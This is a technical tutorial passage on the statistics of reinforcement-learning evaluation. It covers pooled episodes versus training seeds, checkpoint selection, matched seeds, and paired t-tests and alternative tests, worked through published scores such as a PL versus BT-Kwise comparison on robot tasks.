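If only simulator steps are counted, a training run of 100,000 steps is equivalent to 200 evaluation episodes of 500 steps each. The formula then gives about 7 episodes per seed for BT-Kwise on Door Close and about 60 for PL on Button Press, both at K = 5. A training step takes more compute than an evaluation step, so the real optimum is higher in both cases. A study that uses the same number of episodes for every task would do better to choose that number for the task with the steadiest policies, because extra episodes take little compute.

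### The error of pooling episodes

Ignoring the seeds and counting episodes can overstate the evidence for a difference between methods. On Button Press with K = 5, the PL policies succeeded in 26 of 100 episodes and the BT-Kwise policies in 7 of 100. The standard test for comparing two proportions divides the difference of 19 points by a standard error of 5.2 points, which gives $z = 3.6$ and a p-value of about 0.0003. This would be very strong evidence if the 200 episodes were independent observations, but they come from only ten trained policies. The paired t-test that Katkuri and colleagues applied to the seed scores gives p = 0.045, about 150 times as large.

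Twenty episodes of one policy all come from the same training run, so they are not independent evidence about the method. If the arm never happened to reach the button early in training, the policy fails all 20 episodes for that same reason. Those failures show that this policy is bad, but very little about what the method would produce with another seed.

This problem with the pooled test gets worse as evaluation gets longer. Running the same ten policies for 200 episodes each, with the same success rates, would raise $z$ from 3.6 to 11.4 with no new training runs. A researcher could make the p-value as small as they liked by running more episodes with the policies they already have.

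When seeds vary a lot, pooling episodes can produce false positives most of the time. Suppose two identical methods have seeds that vary as much as those of BT-Kwise on Door Close, again with five seeds per method and 20 episodes per seed. The difference between their means would have a standard error of 31 points, but the pooled test would use about 7. By a normal approximation, it would find a significant difference in roughly two out of three studies, when it should do so in one out of 20.

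Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent episodes, each from a freshly trained policy, would give an equally precise mean. With $n$ seeds the answer is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = n \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + E[p(1-p)]}{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + E[p(1-p)]/m}.$$

The 100 episodes give about as much information as 6 independent episodes for BT-Kwise on Door Close, 51 for PL on Button Press with K = 5, and 90 for PL on Drawer Open with K = 4. Pooling does less harm in the last case, but a researcher can know this only from the per-seed scores, and anyone who has those scores has no reason to pool.

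Li and colleagues give an example of how much the two kinds of uncertainty can differ. They asked whether pretraining on human recordings helps a robot more when it isn't given the coordinates of objects and goals. Hiding the coordinates instead reduced the benefit of pretraining by an average of 8.62 points across six tasks. To see how much this result depended on the starting positions, they resampled the 144 positions per task with replacement 5,000 times and recalculated the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages ran from −10.19 to −7.06 points, well below zero.

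The average came from only two training seeds, which gave −18.29 and +1.04 points. A standard 95% confidence interval based on these two values runs from about −131 to +114 points (calculated from the published figures), so they are almost no help in predicting the result of a third seed. Li and colleagues point out that their narrow interval covers only the evaluation of the policies they had already trained. The pooled test on Button Press is likewise valid only for the policies tested. The five PL policies almost certainly press the button more often than the five BT-Kwise policies, but the test doesn't show whether the PL method would also do better with new training seeds.

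A pooled percentage can also hide how a typical run performs, even with many seeds. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents in a small simulated world where visiting three gene sites in the right order, one of them twice, switches a patient to a recovery phase. An agent with no memory of earlier visits reached recovery in 42.2% of 2,500 episodes, but success varied widely between seeds. By the end of training, half of the 50 seeds had produced policies that usually reached recovery, while 16 had produced policies that did so in at most 15% of episodes. Corazza and colleagues therefore report both the pooled percentage and the share of successful seeds, and base the confidence interval for the pooled figure on the 50 training seeds.

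### Which checkpoint to score

A policy changes throughout training, so the score also depends on when the researcher measures it. Programs usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Katkuri and colleagues evaluate ten checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps, and report the result from the last one.

The final checkpoint is the simplest choice, and it prevents the researcher from picking a flattering moment. But some policies are unstable. In the gene-site world, Corazza and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and gave it the last four observations as input. They tested it every 1,000 steps for 500,000 steps. Over the last 20 checkpoints, 39 of its 50 seeds fell at least once from 90% success or more to 20% or less. Stopping such an agent a few thousand steps earlier or later could turn a good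 score into a bad one. All 50 seeds of their own method stayed at 98% or above over the same stretch.

Averaging the last few checkpoints smooths out these swings. Suppose a policy's true success rate fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{check}}$, and the fluctuations are independent. The variance of a seed's average over $c$ checkpoints is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{check}}}{c} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{c\,m}.$$

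With a single checkpoint, we cannot separate the first two terms, so instability looks like variation between seeds. Averaging three checkpoints divides the second and third terms by three. In the running example, this would take no extra computation because the evaluations at 80,000, 90,000 and 100,000 steps already exist. However, the average describes a mixture of policies, none of which anyone would deploy, and it understates the performance of a method that is still improving quickly when training ends. Corazza and colleagues use a version of this rule for their learning curves, giving older checkpoints less weight. The average is still one number per seed, and the checkpoints of one run are no more independent than its episodes.

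Choosing the best checkpoint is the riskiest rule, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 50% at all ten checkpoints, and each evaluation uses 20 new random starts. The best of the ten scores will average about 67% (calculated from the binomial distribution). The size of this error depends on the method, so the rule can create a difference between methods or exaggerate a real one. For example, a method stuck at 0% gains nothing, while one that hovers around 50% gains about 17 points.

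The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of episodes and score it on a new set. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) did this in *SR-Reward* for a method that learns a reward from expert demonstrations. They tested each policy on 25 episodes every 10,000 training steps, which gives about 100 candidate checkpoints in a run of one million steps. For each of five seeds, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average return, ran it for 50 new episodes, and used the average return over those episodes as the seed's score. A checkpoint may have been chosen partly by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the new episodes, so the score is an unbiased measurement of the chosen policy.

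Scoring the best checkpoint is more generous than scoring the final one, even when the best checkpoint is rescored on fresh episodes, because it shows how good a policy the method can produce when someone can test every candidate. Azad and colleagues had to measure the true return about 100 times per run to choose the best checkpoint, and people who need a learned reward often have no true return to measure. Comparing methods by their best checkpoints can still be fair if every method gets the same number of candidates and selection episodes.

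Selecting the best *seed* causes the same error on a larger scale. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with rewards decided by a coin toss, and scored each run by its accuracy on held-out problems after 500 steps. In one condition, a model that started at 13.5% reached 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the mean gain over the 16 runs was 4.5 points. The best run is relevant to their study of what training can bring out of a model, and they report the mean gain as well. Using the best run to compare methods would be badly misleading. The best of 16 runs also tends to beat the best of five even when nothing else differs.

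Researchers need to choose the checkpoint rule before they see the results. If they try all three rules and report the one with the clearest difference, they add another selection step that running fresh episodes cannot correct.

### Testing every policy on the same starts

Some starting positions are harder than others, so scores can differ just because one method's policies were tested on easier positions than another's. Researchers can prevent this by drawing one list of starting positions, usually stored as random seeds for resetting the simulator, and testing every policy on it. These reset seeds are separate from the training seeds. Li and colleagues use the same 144 reset seeds per task for all the methods in a comparison, and Corazza and colleagues use the same 50 for every training seed.

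A shared list makes differences between policies more precise when the policies find the same positions hard. Take one policy that succeeds from 50% of positions and another that succeeds from 40%, all of them positions where the first succeeds too. With a separate random list of 20 for each, episode noise gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 15.7 points. With a shared list it is only 6.7 points. In general, the episode noise in the difference has the variance

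$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\,(p_{AB} - p_A p_B)}{m},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of positions from which both policies succeed. If the two succeed independently of each other, the last term is zero and sharing the list brings no gain, though it does no harm either.

The fixed list gives every policy the same starts, but only partly equalises what follows. In the gene-site world of Corazza and colleagues, the environment replaces 5% of the agent's moves with random ones, and once two policies have taken different actions, the same random draw affects them in different situations. Their claim that differences under the fixed list reflect the quality of the policies and not chance in the environment is therefore a little too strong.

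If a fixed list of 20 starting positions happens to include too many easy ones, every policy's score is too high, and adding seeds does not correct the mean. The spread between seeds does not reveal this error. The error largely cancels when a study compares two methods on the same list, but it remains in each method's own success rate. Only a longer list protects against it, so having many starting positions matters more for a study that reports "this method opens the drawer 86% of the time" than for one that only tests which of two methods is better.

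A checkpoint's final score must come from different starting positions than those used to select it, because it may have been selected for happening to do well on those positions. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution when they reused 12 trained policies in their experiment with hidden coordinates. They tested the old and new policies on the same new starting positions instead of carrying over the old scores.

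Katkuri and colleagues do not say whether PL and BT-Kwise were evaluated on the same 20 positions. If they were not, the comparison is still fair, since neither method had a systematic advantage, but the differences between their scores are noisier than necessary. On Button Press with K = 5, episode noise makes up a third to a half of the variance, so a longer shared list of positions would have made the one comparison that came close to showing a difference more precise, with little extra computation.

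## Matching seeds across methods

To compare two methods with five training runs each, a researcher can use ten different seeds or run both methods on the same five, as Katkuri and colleagues did. With matched seeds, the researcher can subtract one method's score from the other's for each seed and analyse the five differences. This helps if a seed that is lucky for one method also tends to be lucky for the other, because the shared luck cancels in the difference. How much luck two runs share depends on how much of the training the seed controls.

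### What a shared seed holds fixed

A shared seed can make much of early training the same across methods. Two programs that build the same networks in the same order begin with the same weights, and their simulators can begin from the same positions. In the running example, the methods can also share the warm-up, the 18 rounds of exploration before the first VLM query. PL and BT-Kwise should behave the same way during these rounds, so on a perfectly repeatable machine they would finish the warm-up with the same policy and the same stored images. With the same K, they would also send the same images to the VLM in their first round of queries.

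After that, the runs diverge because the two fitting rules turn the same rankings into different rewards, so the policies take different actions and the next images differ. The study is meant to measure the effect of the fitting rule, but the divergence also introduces new chance differences between the runs. For example, if PL's arm happens to catch the drawer handle in round 25 and BT-Kwise's arm just misses it, the two runs may have little in common from then on.

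PL and BT-Kwise can also soon use different random numbers for exploration and for choosing images, even if both start from seed 0. This happens if every part of the program takes its numbers in sequence from one generator, because the two methods use up different amounts of them during reward training. With K = 5, PL adds four rankings to its training data in each round, while BT-Kwise adds 40 pairs, and shuffling 40 items normally takes more random numbers than shuffling four. Training can also stop early, after a number of passes that depends on the data.

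Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that graphics processors and machine learning software can give different results with the same seed. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow when a policy produces its own training data.

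Katkuri and colleagues list two machines with different processors and graphics drivers. On one, they also had the reward model score images in batches of 128 instead of 512, which can change the rounding too. They do not say which runs used which machine. If the two runs of a matched pair used different machines, even their warm-ups may not have been identical.

The VLM is probably a larger source of uncontrolled randomness. It runs on OpenAI's servers, where a seed set on the researcher's computer has no effect. Katkuri and colleagues report neither a seed nor a temperature for it (temperature controls how random the replies are). Their prompt requires a complete ranking even when the differences between images are subtle, so the VLM may order near-identical images differently each time. A program could store each reply and reuse it when another method sends the same request. For PL and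 BT-Kwise, that would help in the first round but hardly at all once their images differ.

A safer way to share the warm-up is to run it once per seed, save the images, the networks and the state of the random number generators, and start every method from that copy. Hardware differences then cannot make the warm-up differ between methods, though this does not stop the runs from diverging afterwards. For the eight learned-reward methods in the running example, it would also save about 8% of the simulator steps.

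### Separate random streams

A program can avoid some of this drift by giving the agent and the environment separate random number generators. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with an example from Puddle World, a small navigation task with random starting positions. Two agents are identical except that one has an extra network output for predicting the next state, so its network uses more random numbers for its starting weights. If the agent and the environment share a generator, the program then picks the starting position from a different point in the random sequence, and the two agents start in different places even though both use seed 0.

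If the environment has its own random number generator, the two agents start in the same place. They then see the same observations only while they take the same actions, so Patterson and colleagues overstate the match when they say that the agents would see exactly the same sequence. The starting positions of later episodes can also differ if the environment uses the same generator for random events during an episode. Giving each episode its own seed keeps the starting positions matched.

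Corazza and colleagues describe a working way to match seeds in their study of the simulated patient. Runs with the same seed number start from the same random number generator state, whichever method they use. The agents that store their values in a table all derive the environment's randomness from that state in the same way, but the neural-network agents first split off a separate stream for their starting weights. To compare two methods, they average the 50 differences between runs with the same seed number.

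A program can go further and create a new generator for each purpose in each round, with a seed computed from the training seed, the name of the purpose and the round number. If BT-Kwise needs more random numbers for shuffling in round 30, the random numbers for exploration in round 31 stay the same. Both methods could sample the same positions in the image store throughout training, although the images at those positions would differ. Katkuri and colleagues do not explain what their seeds control, so "matched" may mean little more than that the runs had the same seed number.

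### The variance of a paired difference

Let $Y_{1,i}$ and $Y_{2,i}$ be the scores of two methods on seed $i$, and let $D_i = Y_{1,i} - Y_{2,i}$ be their paired difference. Across seeds, the scores have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The correlation $\rho$ between the two scores on the same seed is

$$\rho = \frac{E[(Y_1-\mu_1)(Y_2-\mu_2)]}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

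The variance of one difference is the average of its squared distance from $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = E\big[\big((Y_1-\mu_1)-(Y_2-\mu_2)\big)^2\big] = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Different seeds are independent of each other, so averaging over $n$ of them divides the variance by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}.$$

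If each method has its own seeds, the methods' scores are independent and the last term is zero. Matching therefore affects the comparison's precision only through $\rho$.

When both methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula simplifies to $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of seeds would. At a correlation of 0.9, five matched seeds estimate the difference as precisely as 50 separate seeds per method. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a correlation of −0.5 increases it by half. When the correlation is negative, seeds that are good for one method tend to be bad for the other, so the differences vary more than they would with separate seeds.

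The gain is smaller when the methods vary by different amounts. If one standard deviation is three times the other, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by only 30%. Noise from the evaluation episodes limits the gain further because it weakens the correlation between scores. On Button Press with K = 5, the two methods' scores would correlate at only about 0.6 even if their true success rates were perfectly correlated, unless the episodes shared starting positions.

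### Seed-level correlations in two studies

Sharma (2025) measured these correlations in a simulated economy in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* One hundred households learn how much to work and save, while a government learns to set taxes and spending. Sharma trained this system with and without a universal basic income as an extra policy instrument, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The government had one of three objectives: raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP per person and from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

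A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone has the same amount.

| Effect of adding the basic income | Estimate | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient, income | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
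| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The paired interval is about a tenth as wide as the unpaired one for GDP and less than a quarter as wide for wealth inequality. The two inequality measures and the tax share show an effect only with pairing, and income inequality barely does even then. Both columns use the same 44 runs, so the unpaired intervals are wider because their calculation ignores the pairs, not because Sharma drew unluckier seeds.

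The correlations between PL and BT-Kwise, calculated from the scores that Katkuri and colleagues published, look nothing like this.

| Correlation across five seeds | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 0.23 | −1.00 | −0.36 |
| Door Close | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Button Press | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The correlations average about 0.02. The correlation of −1.00 would be very surprising in a large sample, but it comes from only five seeds. PL scored 85, 85, 80, 80 and 100 on them, and BT-Kwise scored 85, 85, 100, 100 and 50, so the best seed for PL was the worst for BT-Kwise. Randomly shuffling the BT-Kwise scores among the seeds would reproduce this pattern one time in 30. These PL scores also vary mostly because of episode noise, which leaves little real variation for the methods to share. The pattern is most likely a coincidence, but it still raises the standard error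 of the difference from 9.8 points without pairing to 12.8 with pairing.

A correlation from five points is very uncertain. If the true correlation is zero and the scores follow a bell curve, half of five-seed correlations fall outside −0.40 to 0.40, and their standard deviation is 0.50. The nine values in the table have a standard deviation of 0.51, so chance alone could produce their whole spread. A single value of 0.47 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.70 to 0.96. Sharma's lowest correlation, 0.68 from 22 seeds, has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.86.

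Averaging the nine values reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. If they were independent, the interval around their average would run from about −0.4 to 0.4, but they may not be fully independent because they come from the same five seed numbers and three tasks. A modest positive correlation remains possible, but correlations as high as most of Sharma's look very unlikely.

In an ablation by Katkuri and colleagues on Drawer Open, with one ranking of three images per round, the correlation between PL and BT-Kwise success rates over five seeds is only 0.08. Seed 0 alone could suggest that the two methods share bad starts, since both had 0% success. Seed 3 gave 85% with PL and 0% with BT-Kwise, and seed 2 gave 15% with PL and 100% with BT-Kwise.

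The two studies probably differ because their paired runs stay alike for different lengths of time. Sharma suggests that the economy tends to settle into one of a few fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income then changes the outcome within that regime. In support, Sharma reports that adding the basic income typically changed GDP per person by 6% to 15% as much as changing the seed did. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50% to 70%, which fits the generally lower correlations for that measure.

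Robot runs could behave the same way if early luck in the warm-up decided whether the arm ever learned the task, but the correlations show no sign of this. From the first round of labels, PL and BT-Kwise train on different rewards and then on different images, and no seed controls the VLM. Sharma warns that pairing helps less in such cases, where the seed doesn't control important randomness or the methods use their random numbers differently.

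### The price of pairing

A confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by the standard error times a multiplier. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information for estimating the spread. Five paired differences have four degrees of freedom, because the fifth distance from the mean follows from the other four. Two separate groups of five scores have four each, or eight in total if the groups have equal variance. With fewer degrees of freedom, the estimate of the spread is less reliable, so the multiplier is larger.

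At five seeds, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 with pairing and 2.31 without. If the correlation is zero, pairing therefore makes the interval about 20% wider. To break even, it has to reduce the standard error by the same proportion as it raises the multiplier. With equal variances, this requires

$$\sqrt{1-\rho} < \frac{2.306}{2.776}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho > 0.31.$$

The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of seeds.

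| Seeds per method | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, unpaired | Correlation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

When the correlation is zero, pairing loses efficiency with the three to ten seeds that most studies use. Sharma writes that it loses none, which is true of the variance formula and nearly true of an interval based on 22 seeds.

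In the running example, pairing reduces the standard error in six of the nine comparisons, but it narrows the interval in only two, both on Door Close. With K = 3, for example, the interval shrinks from ±57 to ±50 points. These figures assume that both methods have equal variance. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, has fewer than eight degrees of freedom when the variances differ. The paired intervals are narrower than the Welch intervals in four of the nine comparisons, negligibly so in one.

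### The case for and against pairing

In their 2019 guide to statistical tests, Colas and colleagues treat reinforcement learning runs as independent and unpaired. All six tests they review compare two separate groups of scores. They also recommend using a different random seed for each run, because the seed is not a setting to be tuned. Researchers who follow this advice across both methods have no matched pairs, so an unpaired test is correct.

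Patterson and colleagues agree that nobody should tune the seed, but they recommend pairing. They argue that an unlucky start, such as a difficult position, can hold back both agents on the same seed without changing which one does better. They illustrate this with two algorithms, DQN and EQRC, on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Early in training, the two average learning curves look almost the same, but a plot of the paired differences makes the comparison clearer.

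This example overstates the benefit of pairing because it compares the paired differences with a check of whether two separate confidence intervals overlap. That check is too strict even for unpaired data. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the means are two half-widths apart, but in a large sample an unpaired test needs a gap of only about 1.4 half-widths to reach significance. An unpaired test would therefore also give some of the apparent gain.

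A stronger argument for pairing is that it remains valid whatever the correlation $\rho$. The spread of the differences already includes the effect of $\rho$, so there is no need to estimate it. An unpaired test on matched seeds assumes that $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is actually 0.5, the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely and misses real differences. If $\rho$ is −0.5, an approximate calculation for five seeds gives a false positive rate of about 10%, twice the intended rate. Five seeds are too few to rule out a negative correlation, even if one may seem unlikely.

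Matching also has practical drawbacks. If one run crashes and cannot be repeated, the comparison loses the other run of the pair as well. A researcher can pair a new method's scores with published ones only if the earlier study listed its seeds and the new code uses them in the same way. Separate random streams also take some care to program. But using a fixed list of seeds for all methods makes it harder to give a favoured method the luckier seeds.

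The disagreement is therefore more about whether the results of matched runs are positively correlated than about statistics. Colas and colleagues assume they are not, while Patterson and colleagues expect they often are. Sharma shows that the correlation can be very strong, but only for one simulator and a small change to one policy. For reward learning from a hosted VLM, the running example gives no evidence of a useful correlation, though it has too few seeds to exclude one.

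### Choosing before seeing the data

Researchers should decide whether to match seeds before training, then use the test that fits that design. Matching makes sense when the methods differ in one component, the seed controls most of the randomness, and the matched runs are likely to stay similar for a long time. Earlier experiments with related methods can help predict the correlation between matched results, if they used enough seeds to estimate it. With five seeds and roughly equal variances, the expected correlation should be above 0.31 to justify matching.

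If there is no good reason to expect the methods' results on the same seed to be correlated, each method can have its own seeds, such as 0 to 4 for one and 5 to 9 for the other, with an unpaired test that allows for unequal variances. This keeps the degrees of freedom that pairing would lose and makes the two groups independent by design. With ten or more seeds, the choice matters less, and pairing is a reasonable default because even a weak positive correlation makes up for the lost degrees of freedom.

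Researchers should choose the test before seeing the scores they will compare. If the two methods' scores have a true correlation of zero across seeds, a sample of five seeds will still show a correlation above 0.31 about 30% of the time, so a researcher who checks the correlation first will often choose the paired test for no good reason. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value is worse, because it gives two chances of a false positive. The study plan should specify the seeds, the test and what happens if a run fails.

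Studies that have already matched their seeds should use the paired test, even if they now expect little correlation. Katkuri and colleagues used it, although the correlation was sometimes too low for pairing to narrow the interval, as on Button Press with K = 5, where it was 0.26.

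## Running the paired t-test on five seeds

The paired t-test compares the average of the paired differences with their scatter. Katkuri and colleagues found their one p-value below 0.05 for Button Press with K = 5. That calculation starts from five differences and is easy to repeat by hand.

### The calculation

The first row of the table is PL's score minus BT-Kwise's on each seed. These differences average 19 points, and the other rows show how far each one is from that average.

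| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL minus BT-Kwise | 15 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Distance from the mean | −4 | 26 | −9 | −9 | −4 |
| Squared distance | 16 | 676 | 81 | 81 | 16 |

The squared distances add up to 870. Dividing by four gives a variance of 217.5, so the differences have a standard deviation of 14.7 points and their mean has a standard error of 6.6 points. The test statistic $t$ is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

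$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{19}{14.75/\sqrt{5}} = 2.88.$$

If the true mean difference is zero and the differences follow a bell curve, the $t$-values from repeated five-seed studies follow the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. About 4.5% of those studies would give a $t$ above 2.88 or below −2.88, so the p-value is 0.045, as Katkuri and colleagues report. The test is two-sided, so it counts a large advantage for either method.

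The p-value would be 0.004 if we used a normal distribution instead of the t distribution. That would be correct if we knew the true standard deviation, but an estimate from five differences is very rough. Even if the differences are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 9 to 42 points. Some studies get a large $t$ only because their five differences are close together by chance, and the t distribution has thicker tails to allow for this.

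A large average difference does not guarantee a small p-value. On Drawer Open, Katkuri and colleagues also compared BT-Pairwise, which used four image pairs per round, with a version of PL that used one ranking per round. BT-Pairwise did better by 40 points on average, more than twice the gap on Button Press, but the p-value was 0.093. The five differences varied widely (100, 25, 60, −5 and 20 points), so their mean has a standard error of 18 points.

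On Button Press, PL's biggest win was on seed 1, but that win weakens the evidence for PL because it contributes 676 of the 870 in the sum of squares. Had PL won by only 15 points on that seed, the mean difference would have dropped to 13 points, but $t$ would have risen to 10.6 and the p-value would have been about 0.0004.

The result is also fragile. The comparison used 200 episodes, and if BT-Kwise had succeeded in one more of them on seed 3, the p-value would have been 0.062.

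### The confidence interval

With the multiplier of 2.78 for five matched seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

$$19 \pm 2.776 \times 6.6 = 0.7 \text{ to } 37.3 \text{ points}.$$

Katkuri and colleagues do not report this interval, but it can be calculated from their published scores. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This does not mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 0.7 and 37.3 points, a claim that would also require an assumption about how plausible different values were before the study.

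The interval also contains every true difference that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. True advantages of 2 points and 35 points are both compatible with the five differences. Zero lies just outside the interval because the p-value is just below 0.05. The lower limit of 0.7 points is much smaller than the 5 points that one evaluation episode contributes.

Intervals are even more useful when the p-value is large. On Door Close with K = 5, PL's average was 7 points higher, with a p-value of 0.83. The interval runs from −78 to 92 points, and the difference can only range from −100 to 100, so five seeds gave almost no information about which method is better on that task.

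### Independent seeds and normal differences

The test assumes that the paired differences are independent and roughly normal. Independence means that chance variation in one seed's runs must not affect another's. Separate training runs with different seeds normally satisfy this, but they might not if, for example, OpenAI had changed the VLM halfway through the study, because the early seeds would then share one labeller and the late seeds another. Replacing a seed because its score looked bad would also invalidate the test.

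The paired t-test's normality assumption matters most in small samples. SOWISO's course page *Paired Samples t-test* requires normally distributed differences when there are fewer than 30 pairs. The average of many independent differences is close to normal even if the individual differences are not. The assumption is therefore much less of a worry in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which runs paired t-tests on 50 seeds, but five seeds give too few differences to rely on this averaging effect.

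Success rates cannot be exactly normal, because they are limited to between 0% and 100% and here move in steps of 5 points. On Button Press, three of the five BT-Kwise policies scored zero, so on those seeds the difference equals PL's score and cannot be negative. If most policies on a task either succeed completely or fail completely, the differences cluster near −100, 0 and 100. The differences can also be identical on every seed, in which case their standard deviation is zero and the formula for $t$ divides by zero.

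Researchers sometimes test for normality before they choose a method, often with the Shapiro-Wilk test. For the five Button Press differences, the test gives a p-value of about 0.01 because the difference of 45 is far from the rest. The five Door Close differences at K = 5 pass easily, with a test statistic of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit (both results calculated from the published scores). But three of the five BT-Kwise scores used to calculate the Door Close differences were 0 or 100, so those scores don't look normally distributed.

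Five paired differences are too few to show the shape of the distribution they came from, although they can reveal an extreme value, so passing a normality test is not evidence of normality. Choosing the main test based on that result also adds a decision that depends on the data. It makes more sense to ask which departures from normality would cause false positives and whether the study is likely to have them.

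### Other tests on the same scores

The sign-flip test does not require the differences to be normally distributed. If there is no true difference between the methods and the differences are symmetric around zero, each one is as likely to be positive as negative. A researcher can therefore keep the sizes 15, 45, 10, 10 and 15, try every combination of signs, and count how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed 19 points. Five signs have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and only the all-positive and all-negative ones meet this criterion, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

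The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, which reduces the influence of the difference of 45. All five differences favor PL, so the exact p-value is again 0.0625. Some programs switch to a normal approximation when differences are tied, as they are here. The simplest approximation gives 0.041, which is smaller than any p-value the exact test can produce with five pairs.

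Welch's t-test gives $t$ = 2.51 and a p-value of about 0.04, but it fits this study less well because it does not account for the matched seeds.

The paired bootstrap draws five differences at random from the observed five, with repeats allowed, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the means as a confidence interval.

| Method, applied to Button Press with K = 5 | p-value | 95% interval (points) |
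|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.045 | 0.7 to 37.3 |
| Exact sign-flip test | 0.0625 | – |
| Exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.0625 | – |
| Welch's t-test | 0.040 | 1.2 to 36.8 |
| Paired bootstrap | – | 11 to 32 |

The t-tests give p-values below 0.05 and the exact tests do not, because five pairs are too few for an exact two-sided test to reach that threshold. PL won on every seed, which gives the smallest p-value possible with five pairs, 0.0625. Winning by 90 points on every seed would give the same value. At a threshold of 0.05, an exact two-sided test on five seeds therefore can't produce a false positive or detect a real difference. Any five-seed study would get a "not significant" result from it, so we can't conclude anything about PL from that result.

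The paired t-test can give smaller p-values than a test that doesn't assume the differences are normally distributed. It uses that assumption to calculate how rare a result like this would be, even though five differences contain almost no direct information about rare events. A reader who trusts the assumption can use 0.045, and one who doesn't can use 0.0625. The two values are nearly the same as evidence, and neither is adjusted for the other eight comparisons.

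The five differences also give an exact confidence interval for the median difference, though not at the 95% level. The interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest, here 10 to 45 points. It misses the true median only if the five differences are all above it or all below it. The probability of that is at most 2/32, so the confidence level is at least 93.75%. The t-test concerns the mean difference instead.

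The bootstrap interval is the least trustworthy, although it looks the most precise. All five differences are positive, so every resampled mean is positive too (between 10 and 45), and the interval has to exclude zero. But when two methods are equally good, all five differences have the same sign in about one study in 16. The bootstrap also treats the scatter of the five differences as the true scatter. For normally distributed differences, its interval extends about 1.75 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of the 2.78 needed, which by an approximate calculation gives a false positive rate of roughly 15%.

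The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not follow this advice. It sensibly recommends paired comparisons, but it illustrates them with a bootstrap on five scores per method. The second method scores higher in all five pairs, so the bootstrap interval could not have included zero.

### How often the tests give false positives

Researchers can measure the false positive rate directly in a simulation, because they decide whether a true difference exists. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues drew two groups of scores with the same true mean, or the same median for tests based on ranks. They applied each test at the 0.05 level and counted how often it found a difference. They used normal, skewed and two-peaked (bimodal) distributions, as well as real scores from 192 runs each of SAC and another algorithm, TD3.

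| Test | Both groups from the same distribution | Groups with different shapes or spreads |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, Welch's t-test | Close to 5%, slightly higher for bimodal scores with fewer than 10 seeds | About 7% to 10% with skewed scores, even with many seeds |
| Mann-Whitney test, t-test on ranks | Too high for the t-test on ranks with fewer than 5 seeds | Above 10% for bimodal scores with unequal spreads; very high when only one group is skewed, and rising with more seeds |
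| Permutation test | Too high with fewer than 5 seeds | Similar to the t-tests |
| Bootstrap | Far too high unless there are more than about 40 seeds | Far too high with few seeds |

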